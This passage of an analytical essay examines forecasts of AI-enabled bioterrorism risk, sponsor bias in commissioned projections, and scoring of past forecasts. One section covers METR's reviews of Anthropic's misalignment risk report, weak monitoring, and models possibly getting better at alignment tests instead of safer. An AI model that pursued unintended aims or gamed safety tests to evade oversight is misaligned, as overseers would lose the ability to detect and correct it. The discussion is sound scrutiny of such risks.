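Superforecasters gave similar answers, unlike in 2022. Of the experts, 78 percent had a doctorate and 59 percent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The institute found them in leading laboratories, but also at workshops on AI and biosecurity and in think tanks that specialize in the subject. These experts may well be more worried than the average biologist.

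Neither the memo nor the institute's announcement, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, names a funder, although the announcement invites readers to fund the institute's work. Luca Righetti, a co-author, works at GovAI, the group whose bioterrorism citations 1a3orn audited. None of this makes the numbers wrong, but a study that attracts this much interest from policymakers and donors should state prominently who paid for it.

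The 0.3 percent baseline already includes whatever AI progress each forecaster expected, so the rise to 1.5 percent doesn't mean that AI multiplies the risk by five. For example, a forecaster might give AI a 10 percent chance of passing the virology test and put the risk at 1.5 percent if it passes and 0.3 percent overall. This implies a risk of about 0.17 percent if AI fails, so passing multiplies the risk by nine.

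There is also an error in the other direction. The question assumed that AI would pass the test by early 2026, but most participants didn't expect that until after 2030. If it happened, they would learn that AI was improving much faster than they had thought, in many areas besides virology. Some of the extra risk in their answers may come from that broader progress.

The answers are also inconsistent. A world in which half of non-experts can make a flu virus seems much more dangerous than one in which a chatbot does well on a test, yet the median expert gave the first a slightly lower risk. The difference was a quarter of a percentage point, which is probably noise when the probabilities are this small.

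Williams and colleagues then tested whether AI had already met the virology condition, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that their estimate should have risen to 1.5 percent. But Parry and colleagues began their survey several months later, and their panel's median was again 0.3 percent. The panel and the wording were different, and some respondents may not have known about o3. Still, people seem to have been less alarmed by AI passing the test once it had happened than when they had to imagine it.

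### What AI adds to the internet

An estimate of 1.5 percent includes epidemics that people would cause without AI. The marginal risk that AI adds is about 1.2 percentage points, based on the median expert's figures. To measure it, researchers have to compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet and other existing tools. The MIT exercise with chatbots did not include this comparison.

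Companies can misuse the idea of marginal risk. If a developer compares its new model with the models its competitors already offer, it will usually find little marginal risk. Each competitor can do the same, so all of them can report adding almost no risk while the total keeps rising.

In 2025 the nonprofit Active Site ran a randomized trial with the right comparison group. Parry and colleagues report that 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks with minimal instructions. One group had only the internet, and the other also had several language models from that summer, some with their biological safeguards removed. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed all three of the most important tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group.

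The percentages are consistent with four successes among 77 people in the AI group and five among 76 in the other group. With so few successes, the trial couldn't have detected a modest benefit. Even if ten people in the AI group had succeeded, twice as many as in the other group, the difference could easily have been due to chance. By a standard calculation, the result is compatible with AI raising the success rate by up to about seven percentage points or lowering it by up to about ten.

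The trial was also a test of the people who estimate these risks, because Parry and colleagues had asked them to predict the result.

| Median prediction | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists presumably knew the work best, but their estimates were the least accurate. The groups were small, so this is weak evidence about virologists in general, but it does suggest that experts in a subject aren't necessarily good at estimating how well beginners will do.

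Of the 65 people who answered a second survey after learning the result, 26 lowered their forecast of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. That seems about right for a trial that provided much better evidence than earlier work but was too small to rule out a real effect.

Anthropic's 2025 trial, in which Claude Opus 4 helped people write better attack plans, doesn't contradict this result, since a person can write a good plan and still fail in the lab. Both trials also tested models far weaker than today's. Parry and colleagues' respondents expected only 7 percent of an AI group to succeed if someone repeated the lab trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. But participants in the 2025 study had predicted that AI would succeed on the virology test several years later than it did, so these forecasts could be too low.

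*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) described the research on this question as nascent and often speculative. The Active Site trial is a clear improvement on that research.

### From a trial to deaths per year

Laboratory results don't show how many people AI might kill, because few people who could make a dangerous virus would want to. Righetti built a risk model to link laboratory results to possible deaths. Its six inputs range from the number of people with the means to the number of deaths if an attack caused an epidemic. The model covers only attacks by individuals or very small groups.

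His scenario assumes that AI enables an additional 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps attackers plan. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed his report and gave estimates of their own:

| | Risk per year without the AI gain | Risk per year with it | Expected deaths per year without | Expected deaths per year with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
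| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.0% | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Reviewers' median | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2,000 | 8,000 |

The reviewers' estimates are fairly close to Righetti's, but the reviewers had read his report, so it is hard to treat their estimates as independent. Both sets of estimates are also very uncertain. Righetti's 90 percent range for deaths with AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year.

Righetti concluded that AI with these abilities would meet OpenAI's definition of "severe harm", which he gives as $100 billion. He estimated an increase of 12,000 deaths, which comes to about that amount. His reviewers estimated an increase of 6,000, which comes to $50 billion at the same value per life. So a company could be above or below its own safety threshold depending on whether it used Righetti's estimate or his reviewers'.

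His 2,000 and 14,000 are also the medians of many simulated results. An expected loss, however, is an average, and a few terrible outcomes pull the average well above the median. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, a lopsided pattern that often comes from multiplying uncertain numbers, his ranges imply averages of roughly 8,000 and 58,000. An advocate could cite either pair of figures and accurately call it Righetti's estimate.

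Parry and colleagues' panel thought that laboratory skill mattered less. When the panel's members were asked to imagine a future trial in which 25 percent of people with AI succeeded and only 5 percent of people without it, their median forecast of an outbreak rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent, a little more than double. In Righetti's scenario, the risk rises almost sevenfold. The difference is partly because Righetti's scenario adds help with planning, while the panel's forecast includes laboratory accidents, which wouldn't become much more common if novices had chatbots. The rest seems to be a real disagreement about whether a lack of skill is what stops most would-be attackers.

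### When a company calls the risk low

A company that wants to release a model gains if people believe the risk is low, so its estimate needs the same scrutiny as a safety group's. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers several kinds of catastrophe, including misalignment, in which an AI system acts on aims its developers did not intend.

The case that this risk is low is a chain of claims stated in words instead of numbers. For example, severe misalignment that pervades a model's behavior without Anthropic knowing is "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader might take these phrases to mean a 1 percent chance of misalignment and an 80 percent chance of preventing the harm, which leaves a 0.2 percent chance of misalignment without successful prevention. Another might read them as 5 percent and 60 percent, which leaves 2 percent.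 The chance of a catastrophe would be lower, because the model would also need the ability to cause one, but the two readers' estimates would still differ by a factor of ten.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also reconsidered its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen dangerous requests. The earlier rating apparently assumed a safeguard that was partly missing. In fairness, outsiders know about the gap because Anthropic disclosed it.

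METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

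Quoting only the agreement makes the review sound much more reassuring than it is. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do great damage, the argument for safety weakens with each more capable model, and Anthropic has to make it again from the start.

METR's other reviews that year were similarly mixed. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, although it considered several supporting claims weak. It relied partly on the model's weeks of use without a major incident, which is decent evidence about frequent problems but very little evidence about rare ones. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier report did not adequately support a "very low" rating for the risk from AI automating research.

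METR had much more access for its November reviews. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other AI developers. Readers therefore can't check most of the reasoning.

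That may be a legitimate reason, but it means the conclusion would fail the British Intellectual Property Office's test that evidence be verifiable, as would Anthropic's private test results from 2023. An outside group has now seen the evidence, which is an improvement since 2023, but the public still has to trust that group's account.

More openness would not solve every problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or just better at the tests. METR has no equivalent of the well-known accounting rules that financial auditors can apply.

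### METR's ties to the companies it reviews

METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. Barnes, who heads METR and co-wrote the October review, had earlier written that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI labs, though not from senior decision-makers. She gave this policy and the free model access as examples of conflicting incentives.

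In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers flatly that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some AI lab staff. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. According to Gyges, METR also received $10 million from a RAND program funded by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that this was planned but offers no proof.

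The lack of authority is the most serious of these points because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. For the October review, Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, although it made no redactions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and it set out conditions for independence, including that evaluators hold no equity in the company. Deeper access improves reviews, but it also gives METR more to lose if Anthropic withdraws it.

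METR also has an incentive to find risks. It raises money to monitor the AI industry for catastrophic risk, and donors would have less reason to give if it kept finding nothing to worry about. Its ties to Anthropic have not stopped it from criticizing the company in its reviews, but they are still a good reason to want a second reviewer with the same access.

### Do high stakes justify acting on weak numbers?

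Righetti expects that people will have to make high-stakes decisions about AI under uncertainty they can't remove. Many advocates of safety rules go further and argue that if a disaster would be bad enough, even a poor estimate of its probability justifies action. This argument has some merit, since homeowners buy fire insurance without knowing the chance of a fire in their own house, and good data on epidemics would only be available after epidemics had happened.

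Critics usually reply that this reasoning would justify anything, because an advocate can always make up for a smaller probability by imagining a larger disaster. Break-even probabilities show when they are right. The safeguard in the earlier example cost $1 billion a year and halved the risk of an outbreak that would kill a million people. Its benefits exceed its cost if the annual risk of the outbreak is above 0.024 percent. Whether the true risk is 0.3 or 1.5 percent doesn't affect the decision, since both are far above that threshold. Someone who believes the lower-quartile forecast of 0.005 percent can still reasonably object.

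Now suppose that a ban on advanced AI would cost $500 billion a year in lost output and eliminate the risk of the same outbreak. The ban would be worth its cost only if the annual risk were above 6 percent, four times the median expert's estimate for an AI that matches top virologists, so high stakes don't justify every precaution.

The same ban comes much closer to breaking even when the disaster is human extinction. With eight billion deaths, it would break even at an annual risk of about 1 in 130,000. No survey can establish whether the risk is above or below that. Forecasters disagree by a factor of 200 about the probability of a much smaller disaster, and for extinction the answer depends almost entirely on whose guess is used.

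Opponents of a ban can use the same reasoning. AI might help researchers develop a vaccine in time to stop a natural plague, and a ban might prevent that. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the risk of a natural biological catastrophe at 1 percent, so even a small loss of protection could mean a large expected loss. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* at least uses one calculation to weigh the benefits of science against the catastrophes it might enable. It treats the tournament's forecasts as the best available, which they may be, but the experts and superforecasters who made them disagreed.

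High stakes are therefore a good argument for fairly cheap measures that would be worth their cost under most of the forecasts. Screening orders for synthetic genetic material may be one of them, if it costs around $1 billion a year and works nearly as well as the experts expected. The argument is much weaker for measures that would be worth their cost only under one group's estimates. Companies that want to release a model have to make the same calculation, and a rating of "low" doesn't help them because nobody can tell whether it means above or below 0.024 percent.

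## How far sponsorship shifts results

METR relies on Anthropic for access, and CISAC's team helped PMP Strategy build its assumptions, but neither tie shows that anyone's interest changed the result. To measure a sponsor effect, researchers need many studies of the same question, some with an interested sponsor and some without. AI projections rarely cover the same quantity in the same year, so there seems to be no reliable measurement of the sponsor effect on them. Researchers have measured the effect for courtroom experts, drug studies and central banks.

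### Experts who thought they were working for one side

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files. They led each expert to believe that either the prosecution or the defense had hired them, choosing the side at random. Each expert then scored the offenders on two widely used tests of how dangerous a person is.

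Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defense. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average prosecution expert in that case gave a higher score than about 80 percent of the defense experts.

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the researchers offered experienced practitioners a two-day training workshop in return for paid consulting, so the experts had good reason to think the work was real. In a real trial, lawyers also choose their experts, so the gap between experts on opposing sides is probably wider than in the experiment.

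The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that the effect was much larger on the more subjective of the two tests. Many inputs to AI projections are also judgments, such as PMP's loss rates for creators or the share of tasks that firms will find it profitable to automate. Authors have much less freedom with employment or national output, which come from official statistics.

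### Drug studies and bond purchases

Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, reviewed papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded by others. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of 100 independent studies favored a drug, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often. Standard checks for flaws in study design did not explain the bias, so a sponsored study can pass them and still be biased toward the sponsor.

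Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation, because a company has little reason to pay for a large trial of a drug it expects to fail. The 1.27 also measures how often sponsors get a favorable result, not how much better their products look. Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* notes that 19 of the review's 75 papers covered effect sizes, but that the reviewers couldn't combine them.

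*The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 medical articles on the same problem and separated them by type of study. It reports odds ratios, the odds of a favorable result with sponsorship divided by the odds without it. The last column converts these into percentages, assuming that half of all independent studies favor the product.

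| Type of study | Odds ratio | Sponsored studies favoring the product |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trials | 1.26 | 56% |
| Analyses that combine meta-analyses | 1.37 | 58% |
| Cost-effectiveness studies | 2.09 | 68% |
| Observational studies | 22.4 | 96% |
| All types | 1.39 | 58% |

The figure for observational studies must be very imprecise, because the pooling method gives more weight to precise estimates and the overall ratio is still only 1.39. Cost-effectiveness studies most resemble AI projections, because both require researchers to choose many of the inputs. A sponsor can adjust less in a randomized trial, because researchers have to register their plans in advance. As in the forensic experiment, the effect seems to be larger when there is more room for judgment.

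Economists have studied sponsorship effects far less. In *Fifty shades of QE*, Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2021) compared papers on quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds to stimulate the economy. Central bank researchers found larger effects on output and inflation than academics did. Barrios and colleagues give the average peak effect on output, on a common scale, as 0.28 for central bank papers and 0.11 for the others. They also cite Asatryan and colleagues, who found that estimates of government spending multipliers are 33 percent larger in government-funded research.

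The central bankers could be right, since they know their own policies well. But Fabo and colleagues also found that those who reported larger effects on output had better careers afterward, and that bank managers were substantially involved in producing the research. Weale and Wieladek objected in 2022 that some of the differences lose statistical significance if outliers get less weight. Fabo and colleagues replied that there was no reason to give them less weight, because most came from influential central bank papers in respectable journals. That's a fair answer, but it also means a handful of papers account for much of the gap.

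We can reasonably expect AI projections to favor their sponsors too, especially where the inputs are judgments, but we can't assume the bias is the same size as in other fields. For example, central bankers' being two and a half times as optimistic about bond purchases doesn't justify dividing Google's £400 billion figure by two and a half.

### How a sponsor's interest gets into an honest study

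A sponsor first chooses the question. The University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017), an announcement of the drug review, lists the framing of questions among the ways companies can influence a result. Google's consultants looked for added value, and the Senate staff looked for lost jobs. Even if each answered its own question correctly, a minister would need both answers.

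The sponsor chooses the consultant and can read a firm's earlier reports before hiring it. Stephen Siwek had already written annual studies for rights holders when he estimated the cost of film piracy. This choice can shift results even when consultants are honest, because clients who want large numbers will keep hiring a firm whose usual method produces them.

Many clients also review the assumptions. A client who thinks a draft figure is too low will look for mistakes that made it low, and will probably find some, but has less reason to look for mistakes that made it high. Even if every correction is right, together they raise the estimate.

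A company that controls the data can have the same effect without paying anyone. Barrios and colleagues describe leaked messages from the ride-hailing company Uber about an academic who had finished a commissioned study and wanted data for an independent, unpaid one. Some executives worried that they would "lose editorial control". A senior colleague saw little risk, because Uber could work with the academic on the framing and would decide what data he got. The academic could have truthfully stated that nobody had paid for the study.

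Finally, a sponsor can leave an unwelcome result unpublished, as the European Commission did for more than two years with its piracy study. This is the only form of sponsor influence whose effect a reader can calculate, at least in a simple case.

### Publishing the largest of five honest models

Suppose AI will add £100 billion to a country's output in 2030. Five teams model this honestly, and their estimates are normally distributed around the true figure with a standard deviation of £30 billion. The sponsor publishes only the largest estimate.

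Each estimate has an even chance of being too low, so all five are too low in only one case in 32. In the other 31, the published figure, which is the largest of the five, is too high. The largest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, a gap of about £35 billion here. The sponsor would therefore publish a figure of £135 billion on average, even though no team had exaggerated.

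A reader who knows this can reverse it:

corrected estimate = published figure − selection factor × standard deviation

The selection factor depends on how many models the sponsor chose from. The table applies the correction to a published figure of £135 billion.

| Models the sponsor chose from | Selection factor | Average overstatement | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | £0 | £135bn |
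| 2 | 0.56 | £17bn | £118bn |
| 5 | 1.16 | £35bn | £100bn |
| 10 | 1.54 | £46bn | £89bn |
| 20 | 1.87 | £56bn | £79bn |

The number of unpublished models therefore matters even to someone who will never see them. A reader who thinks one model and five are equally likely should subtract about £17 billion, halfway between the two corrections.

The correction works only on average. If the sponsor published only the largest of five estimates, the corrected figure would still typically miss by about £20 billion. The average of all five would typically miss by only £13 billion and need no correction, so publishing them all would help more than any adjustment a reader can make.

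Readers also have to estimate the scatter, either from other people's projections or by varying the inputs. Because AI projections multiply their inputs, their errors are more likely to be proportional than a fixed amount. If a typical model is off by a factor of two, the largest of five projections will typically be 2.2 times the true value.

The five models could all come from one consultant, who runs a single model with five defensible sets of inputs and shows the client every result. Journalists can cause the same error, even when nobody hides anything, if five sponsors each publish one study and newspapers quote the largest estimate. A sponsor that prefers small numbers, such as a company estimating the harm its product does, would publish the lowest estimate, so the reader would need to add the correction. In all these cases, the correction doesn't remove a mistake that all the models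 share, such as an adoption curve that is too steep.

### How much readers already discount

Barrios and colleagues also measured how much less people trust research when they learn of a conflict of interest. They surveyed economists and a representative sample of 1,500 American adults. Respondents read a short description of a finding, rated how much they believed it, and then learned of a randomly assigned conflict. On average, trust fell by 28 percent.

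The paper's main figure is larger, at 39 percent, because readers already suspect that some papers are conflicted before anyone tells them. If *r* is the fall in trust and *λ* is the share of papers that readers expect to be conflicted, then

discount = r ÷ (1 − λ × (1 − r))

The researchers found potential conflicts of interest in 39 percent of papers in a leading economics journal. With *r* at 0.28 and *λ* at 0.39, the discount relative to a paper that readers know has no conflicts is 0.28 ÷ 0.72, or 39 percent.

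| Disclosed conflict | Discount |
|---|---|
| The company supplying the data can review the results | 58% |
| Consulting fee from an interested party | 41% |
| Research grant from an interested party | 35% |
| Author's political commitments | 16–18% |
| Author's reputation for an earlier position | 13% |

The size of the fee made little difference. A consulting fee of $10,000 reduced trust by 37 percent, and one of $1 million reduced it by 44 percent. Respondents seem to worry less about authors selling their conclusions than about authors persuading themselves. They worried most about client review, which is common in commissioned projections.

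These figures measure suspicion, which may be greater or smaller than the actual bias. They also depend on how the researchers turned words into numbers, for instance by counting "somewhat" less trust as a fall of 20 percent. Only 18 percent of the leading economists they contacted and 8 percent of the others replied, and the researchers had told them the survey's topic in the invitation.

The 39 percent is also a discount on how far a paper should change someone's mind, not on the paper's estimate. A reader who applied it would move less than usual from their earlier belief toward £400 billion, but wouldn't cut that figure to £244 billion.

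### When rival sponsors bring out the truth

If one side hides its unwelcome results, its opponents may reveal them. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) worked out when a decision maker can count on this. In their model, interested parties can withhold facts but can't lie, because the decision maker can verify whatever they present.

A skeptical reader may then not need a second party. Suppose a company knows whether AI will add £0, £100 billion or £200 billion and can prove it, and the reader assumes £0 if the company stays silent. The company will show its proof if the figure is £100 billion or £200 billion, since the reader would otherwise assume £0. It will stay silent only if the figure is £0, so the reader's assumption will be correct. The same reader would give a vague claim the lowest value it allows, counting "over £400 billion" as £400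 billion and "up to £400 billion" as £0.

Readers can infer what a company is withholding only if they know what it wants and what it can prove. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between interested parties doesn't generally lead other readers to the truth, but it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. For example, a company would present the evidence that rules out small gains, and a union would present the evidence that rules out large ones. Gentzkow and Kamenica, who also studied competition in persuasion, say it works if somebody wants people to know the truth, whatever it is.

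AI projections often fail to meet these conditions. A reader can verify a study's data and arithmetic but not its claim about 2030. Outsiders seldom know whether a company has an unpublished study, so they can't infer much when the company publishes nothing.

Some projections that could prove correct have hardly any sponsors. AI companies gain if people expect very capable AI, and so do campaigners who warn of mass unemployment or catastrophe. Few well-funded groups have an interest in projecting that AI will have little effect over the next ten years.

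Consulting several parties can still help when nobody can verify their claims, as Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari note in describing earlier theoretical work. But averaging the claims is a poor way to combine them, because a party can shift the average by exaggerating. If a company claims a benefit of £400 billion and a critic claims zero, the average is £200 billion, and the company can raise it to £250 billion by claiming £500 billion.

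### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

In 2025 at least two people left OpenAI's economic research team amid complaints that the company was holding back unwelcome findings. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September. His farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which summarizes *WIRED*'s reporting. Four people told *WIRED* anonymously that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing work on AI's possible harm to the economy.

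beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reports OpenAI's response that it had only expanded the team's scope. The company also called the team's analysis rigorous and said it covered disruption as well as benefits. In a memo quoted in Briefly's excerpt of the *WIRED* article, Jason Kwon, a senior executive, denied that OpenAI should avoid "hard subjects". He argued that a company that puts AI into the world has to "take agency for the outcomes", and wrote of the need to "build the solutions".

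The departures and the message are good evidence that some of the researchers felt pressure. They don't show that any number OpenAI has published is wrong, and the accounts don't identify a finding that it suppressed. Kwon's position is reasonable for a company, but it could easily lead managers to release good news at once and hold back bad news until they have a remedy to announce with it. Readers would then see only some of the team's results, and they couldn't correct for the missing ones without knowing how many there were.

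AI companies publish some uncomfortable results. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior jobs have become a smaller share of the technical positions the company is hiring for. That is bad news for graduates, but it also makes Anthropic's product look capable, so it is hard to say whether publishing it went against the company's interest.

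### What Anthropic's staff expect and why

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its own employees and the American public mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of responding staff and 39 percent of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of those staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of American workers.

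The two surveys differed in ways that affect the gap. Park (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a detailed Korean summary, gives the samples as 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff. The adults could answer "don't know", and 12 to 21 percent did, depending on the question. The researchers excluded those answers, so the 39 percent is probably 31 to 34 percent of all the adults surveyed. Staff had no "don't know" option, though they could skip a question. The public figure had also risen from 39 to 44 percent when the polling firm asked again in September.

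None of this comes close to explaining a 52-point gap. Financial interest might explain some of it. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a $1 trillion public company. The survey took place about three months before its shares began trading. Employees who own or hope to own shares gain if AI advances quickly.

Staff may also know more about AI. By August, AI agents at Anthropic worked six hours interactively for every hour employees worked, according to Wilmers and colleagues, and individual employees produced more as they adopted new tools. Among staff, 59 percent said that AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26 percent of the adults who used AI at work. Seeing this every day is a good reason to expect more from AI, though perhaps not in hospitals or on building sites, where the work is very different.

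A third explanation is that people who already expected AI to become extremely powerful were more likely to join. Nolan describes a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity, and a person who thought that far-fetched would probably have applied elsewhere. If so, employees' belief came from neither their salary and shares nor anything they learned inside the company.

The survey helps somewhat in telling these apart. Staff and the public largely agreed on what AI could already do, so the staff weren't exaggerating about everything. But present abilities are easy to check, and the forensic experts' bias was also smaller where they had less room for judgment. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, which staff would be unlikely to say if they only wanted to promote their product.

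For a better comparison, Anthropic could separately publish the answers of employees with large and small shareholdings, or ask the same questions of outside researchers who use its models just as heavily but own no shares. If those researchers agreed with the staff, better information would be a more likely explanation for the staff's answers than financial interest. Asking the staff for forecasts for the next six months and scoring them afterward would further test whether they know something that other people don't.

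The distinction matters because the answers lead to very different economic projections. When Sacher and colleagues put them into the model behind Anthropic's growth scenarios, the median adult's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 5.4 percent in 2030, and the median employee's implied 17.1 percent. If employees are better informed, their figure deserves more weight, whatever they stand to gain.

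### Whether discounting by source is an ad hominem

Rejecting a projection because Google paid for it would be an ad hominem, since it attacks the source without addressing the claim. But arithmetic can justify giving the projection less weight. Suppose economists study 200 claims, 100 of them true. Independent researchers confirm 80 of the true claims and, by chance, 5 of the false ones. Of the 85 confirmed claims, 80 are true, so someone who hears that an independent study has confirmed a claim can be 94 percent sure of it.

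Now suppose that interested researchers turn half of their negative results into positive ones, perhaps without noticing. They confirm 90 of the true claims and about 52 of the false ones. Their confirmation therefore justifies only 63 percent confidence, since they might well have confirmed a claim even if it were false. Barrios and colleagues used these rates to model the central bank papers. The calculation does not assume that any particular researcher was dishonest.

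The discount should apply only to what the reader takes on trust. Anyone can repeat the multiplication behind the British government's £117 billion, so it doesn't matter who did it first. It is fair to discount PMP's 30 percent loss rate for digital royalties, because it depends on the word of experts with an interest in the answer. A reader who replaces that rate with a better-supported one shouldn't also discount the new total, because that would count the same suspicion twice.

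Unpaid authors have interests too. A boom would embarrass an academic who has spent years predicting that AI will disappoint, and a safety researcher who gave up another career over the risk of catastrophe would find it hard to conclude that the risk is small. The same applies to Barrios and colleagues, one of whom, Luigi Zingales, had published on economists' conflicts of interest more than a decade earlier. Their findings support a position he had already taken.

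Findings that go against their author's interest deserve extra weight for the same reason. In the survey, economists' trust in a paper on taxes rose by 4 percent when its findings contradicted the author's earlier book and fell by 5 percent when they agreed with it. Public First had little to gain by admitting that its central estimate for 2030 was now close to the government's much lower one, so that admission is more credible than its original £400 billion estimate.

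## How past projections turned out

The sponsor effect is an average over many studies, so it can't show whether a particular projection was right. Sometimes we can find out by waiting and comparing the projection with what happened. The dates for several older projections have passed, and some AI projections are due or far enough along to check.

### How to score a projection

Before looking at what happened, the scorer should write down the claim, its date and the published measure that will settle it. Someone who chooses the measure afterward can nearly always find one that makes the projection look good or bad.

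The scorer should then compare the projection with a simple trend, such as no change or a continuation of last year's growth:

relative error = error of the projection ÷ error of the simple trend

A result below 1 means that the projection beat the trend. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey of 421 people, whose median forecast was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together have annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. The latest figure the survey gave respondents was $4.7 billion, so a forecast of no change would have missed by $25.7 billion. The median forecast missed by $14.4 billion, a relative error of 0.56.

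For probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. The same survey included a question about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were.

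| Would OpenAI raise its rating? | Median forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, from medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy, from low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Brier score | | | 0.26 |

The median forecasts did slightly worse than answering 50 percent every time. But if the second forecast had been 40 percent instead of 30, the score would have been 0.21, so three questions are far too few to judge anyone by. OpenAI decides its own ratings, so an interested party settled the questions. It also dropped a fourth category, persuasion, during the year, so nobody could score that forecast.

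### Why many projections escape scoring

The most common obstacle to checking past projections is their wording, such as "up to £400 billion", or "under the right conditions" when the author doesn't list the conditions.

A warning can also change the outcome. If a government tightens the law because of a projected loss and the loss never occurs, the projection may have been wrong, or the law may have worked. Telling these apart requires a comparison, such as a country that didn't change its law.

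People tend to remember spectacular failures and forget dull successes, so a fair record starts from a complete list of forecasts. State of AI Report (2026), an annual survey of the field, grades every forecast from the previous year's edition. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48 percent, or 57 percent with half credit for partial hits. This rate doesn't show how hard the forecasts were, and forecasters can raise theirs by predicting the obvious.

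### Europe's 1.2 million lost jobs

In March 2010 the International Chamber of Commerce published *Building a Digital Economy*, a study it had commissioned from the Paris firm TERA Consultants. The study estimated that Europe's film, television, music and software industries had lost €10 billion in sales and about 186,000 jobs to piracy in 2008. The consultants then assumed that losses would grow as fast as internet traffic, for which they used forecasts from the network equipment maker Cisco.

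| | Losses grow with file-sharing traffic | Losses grow with all consumer internet traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in traffic per year | Over 18% | Over 24% |
| Lost sales in 2015 | €32bn | €56bn |
| Lost sales, 2008–2015 | €166bn | €240bn |
| Jobs lost by 2015 | 611,300 | 1,216,800 |

TERA Consultants described the first scenario as conservative and the second as an upper limit, but included only the second in their list of main findings. TONO, the Norwegian music authors' society, put the 1.2 million directly below the headline of *Piracy a threat to cultural workers* (2010), though it did mention the assumption that the law would stay much the same.

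Traffic is a poor guide to lost sales. A high-definition film generates far more traffic than a low-quality copy, but either one is still a single pirated film. The second scenario is worse because it uses consumer traffic, which includes legal streaming. If people had switched from piracy to a licensed video service, that scenario would have projected higher piracy losses.

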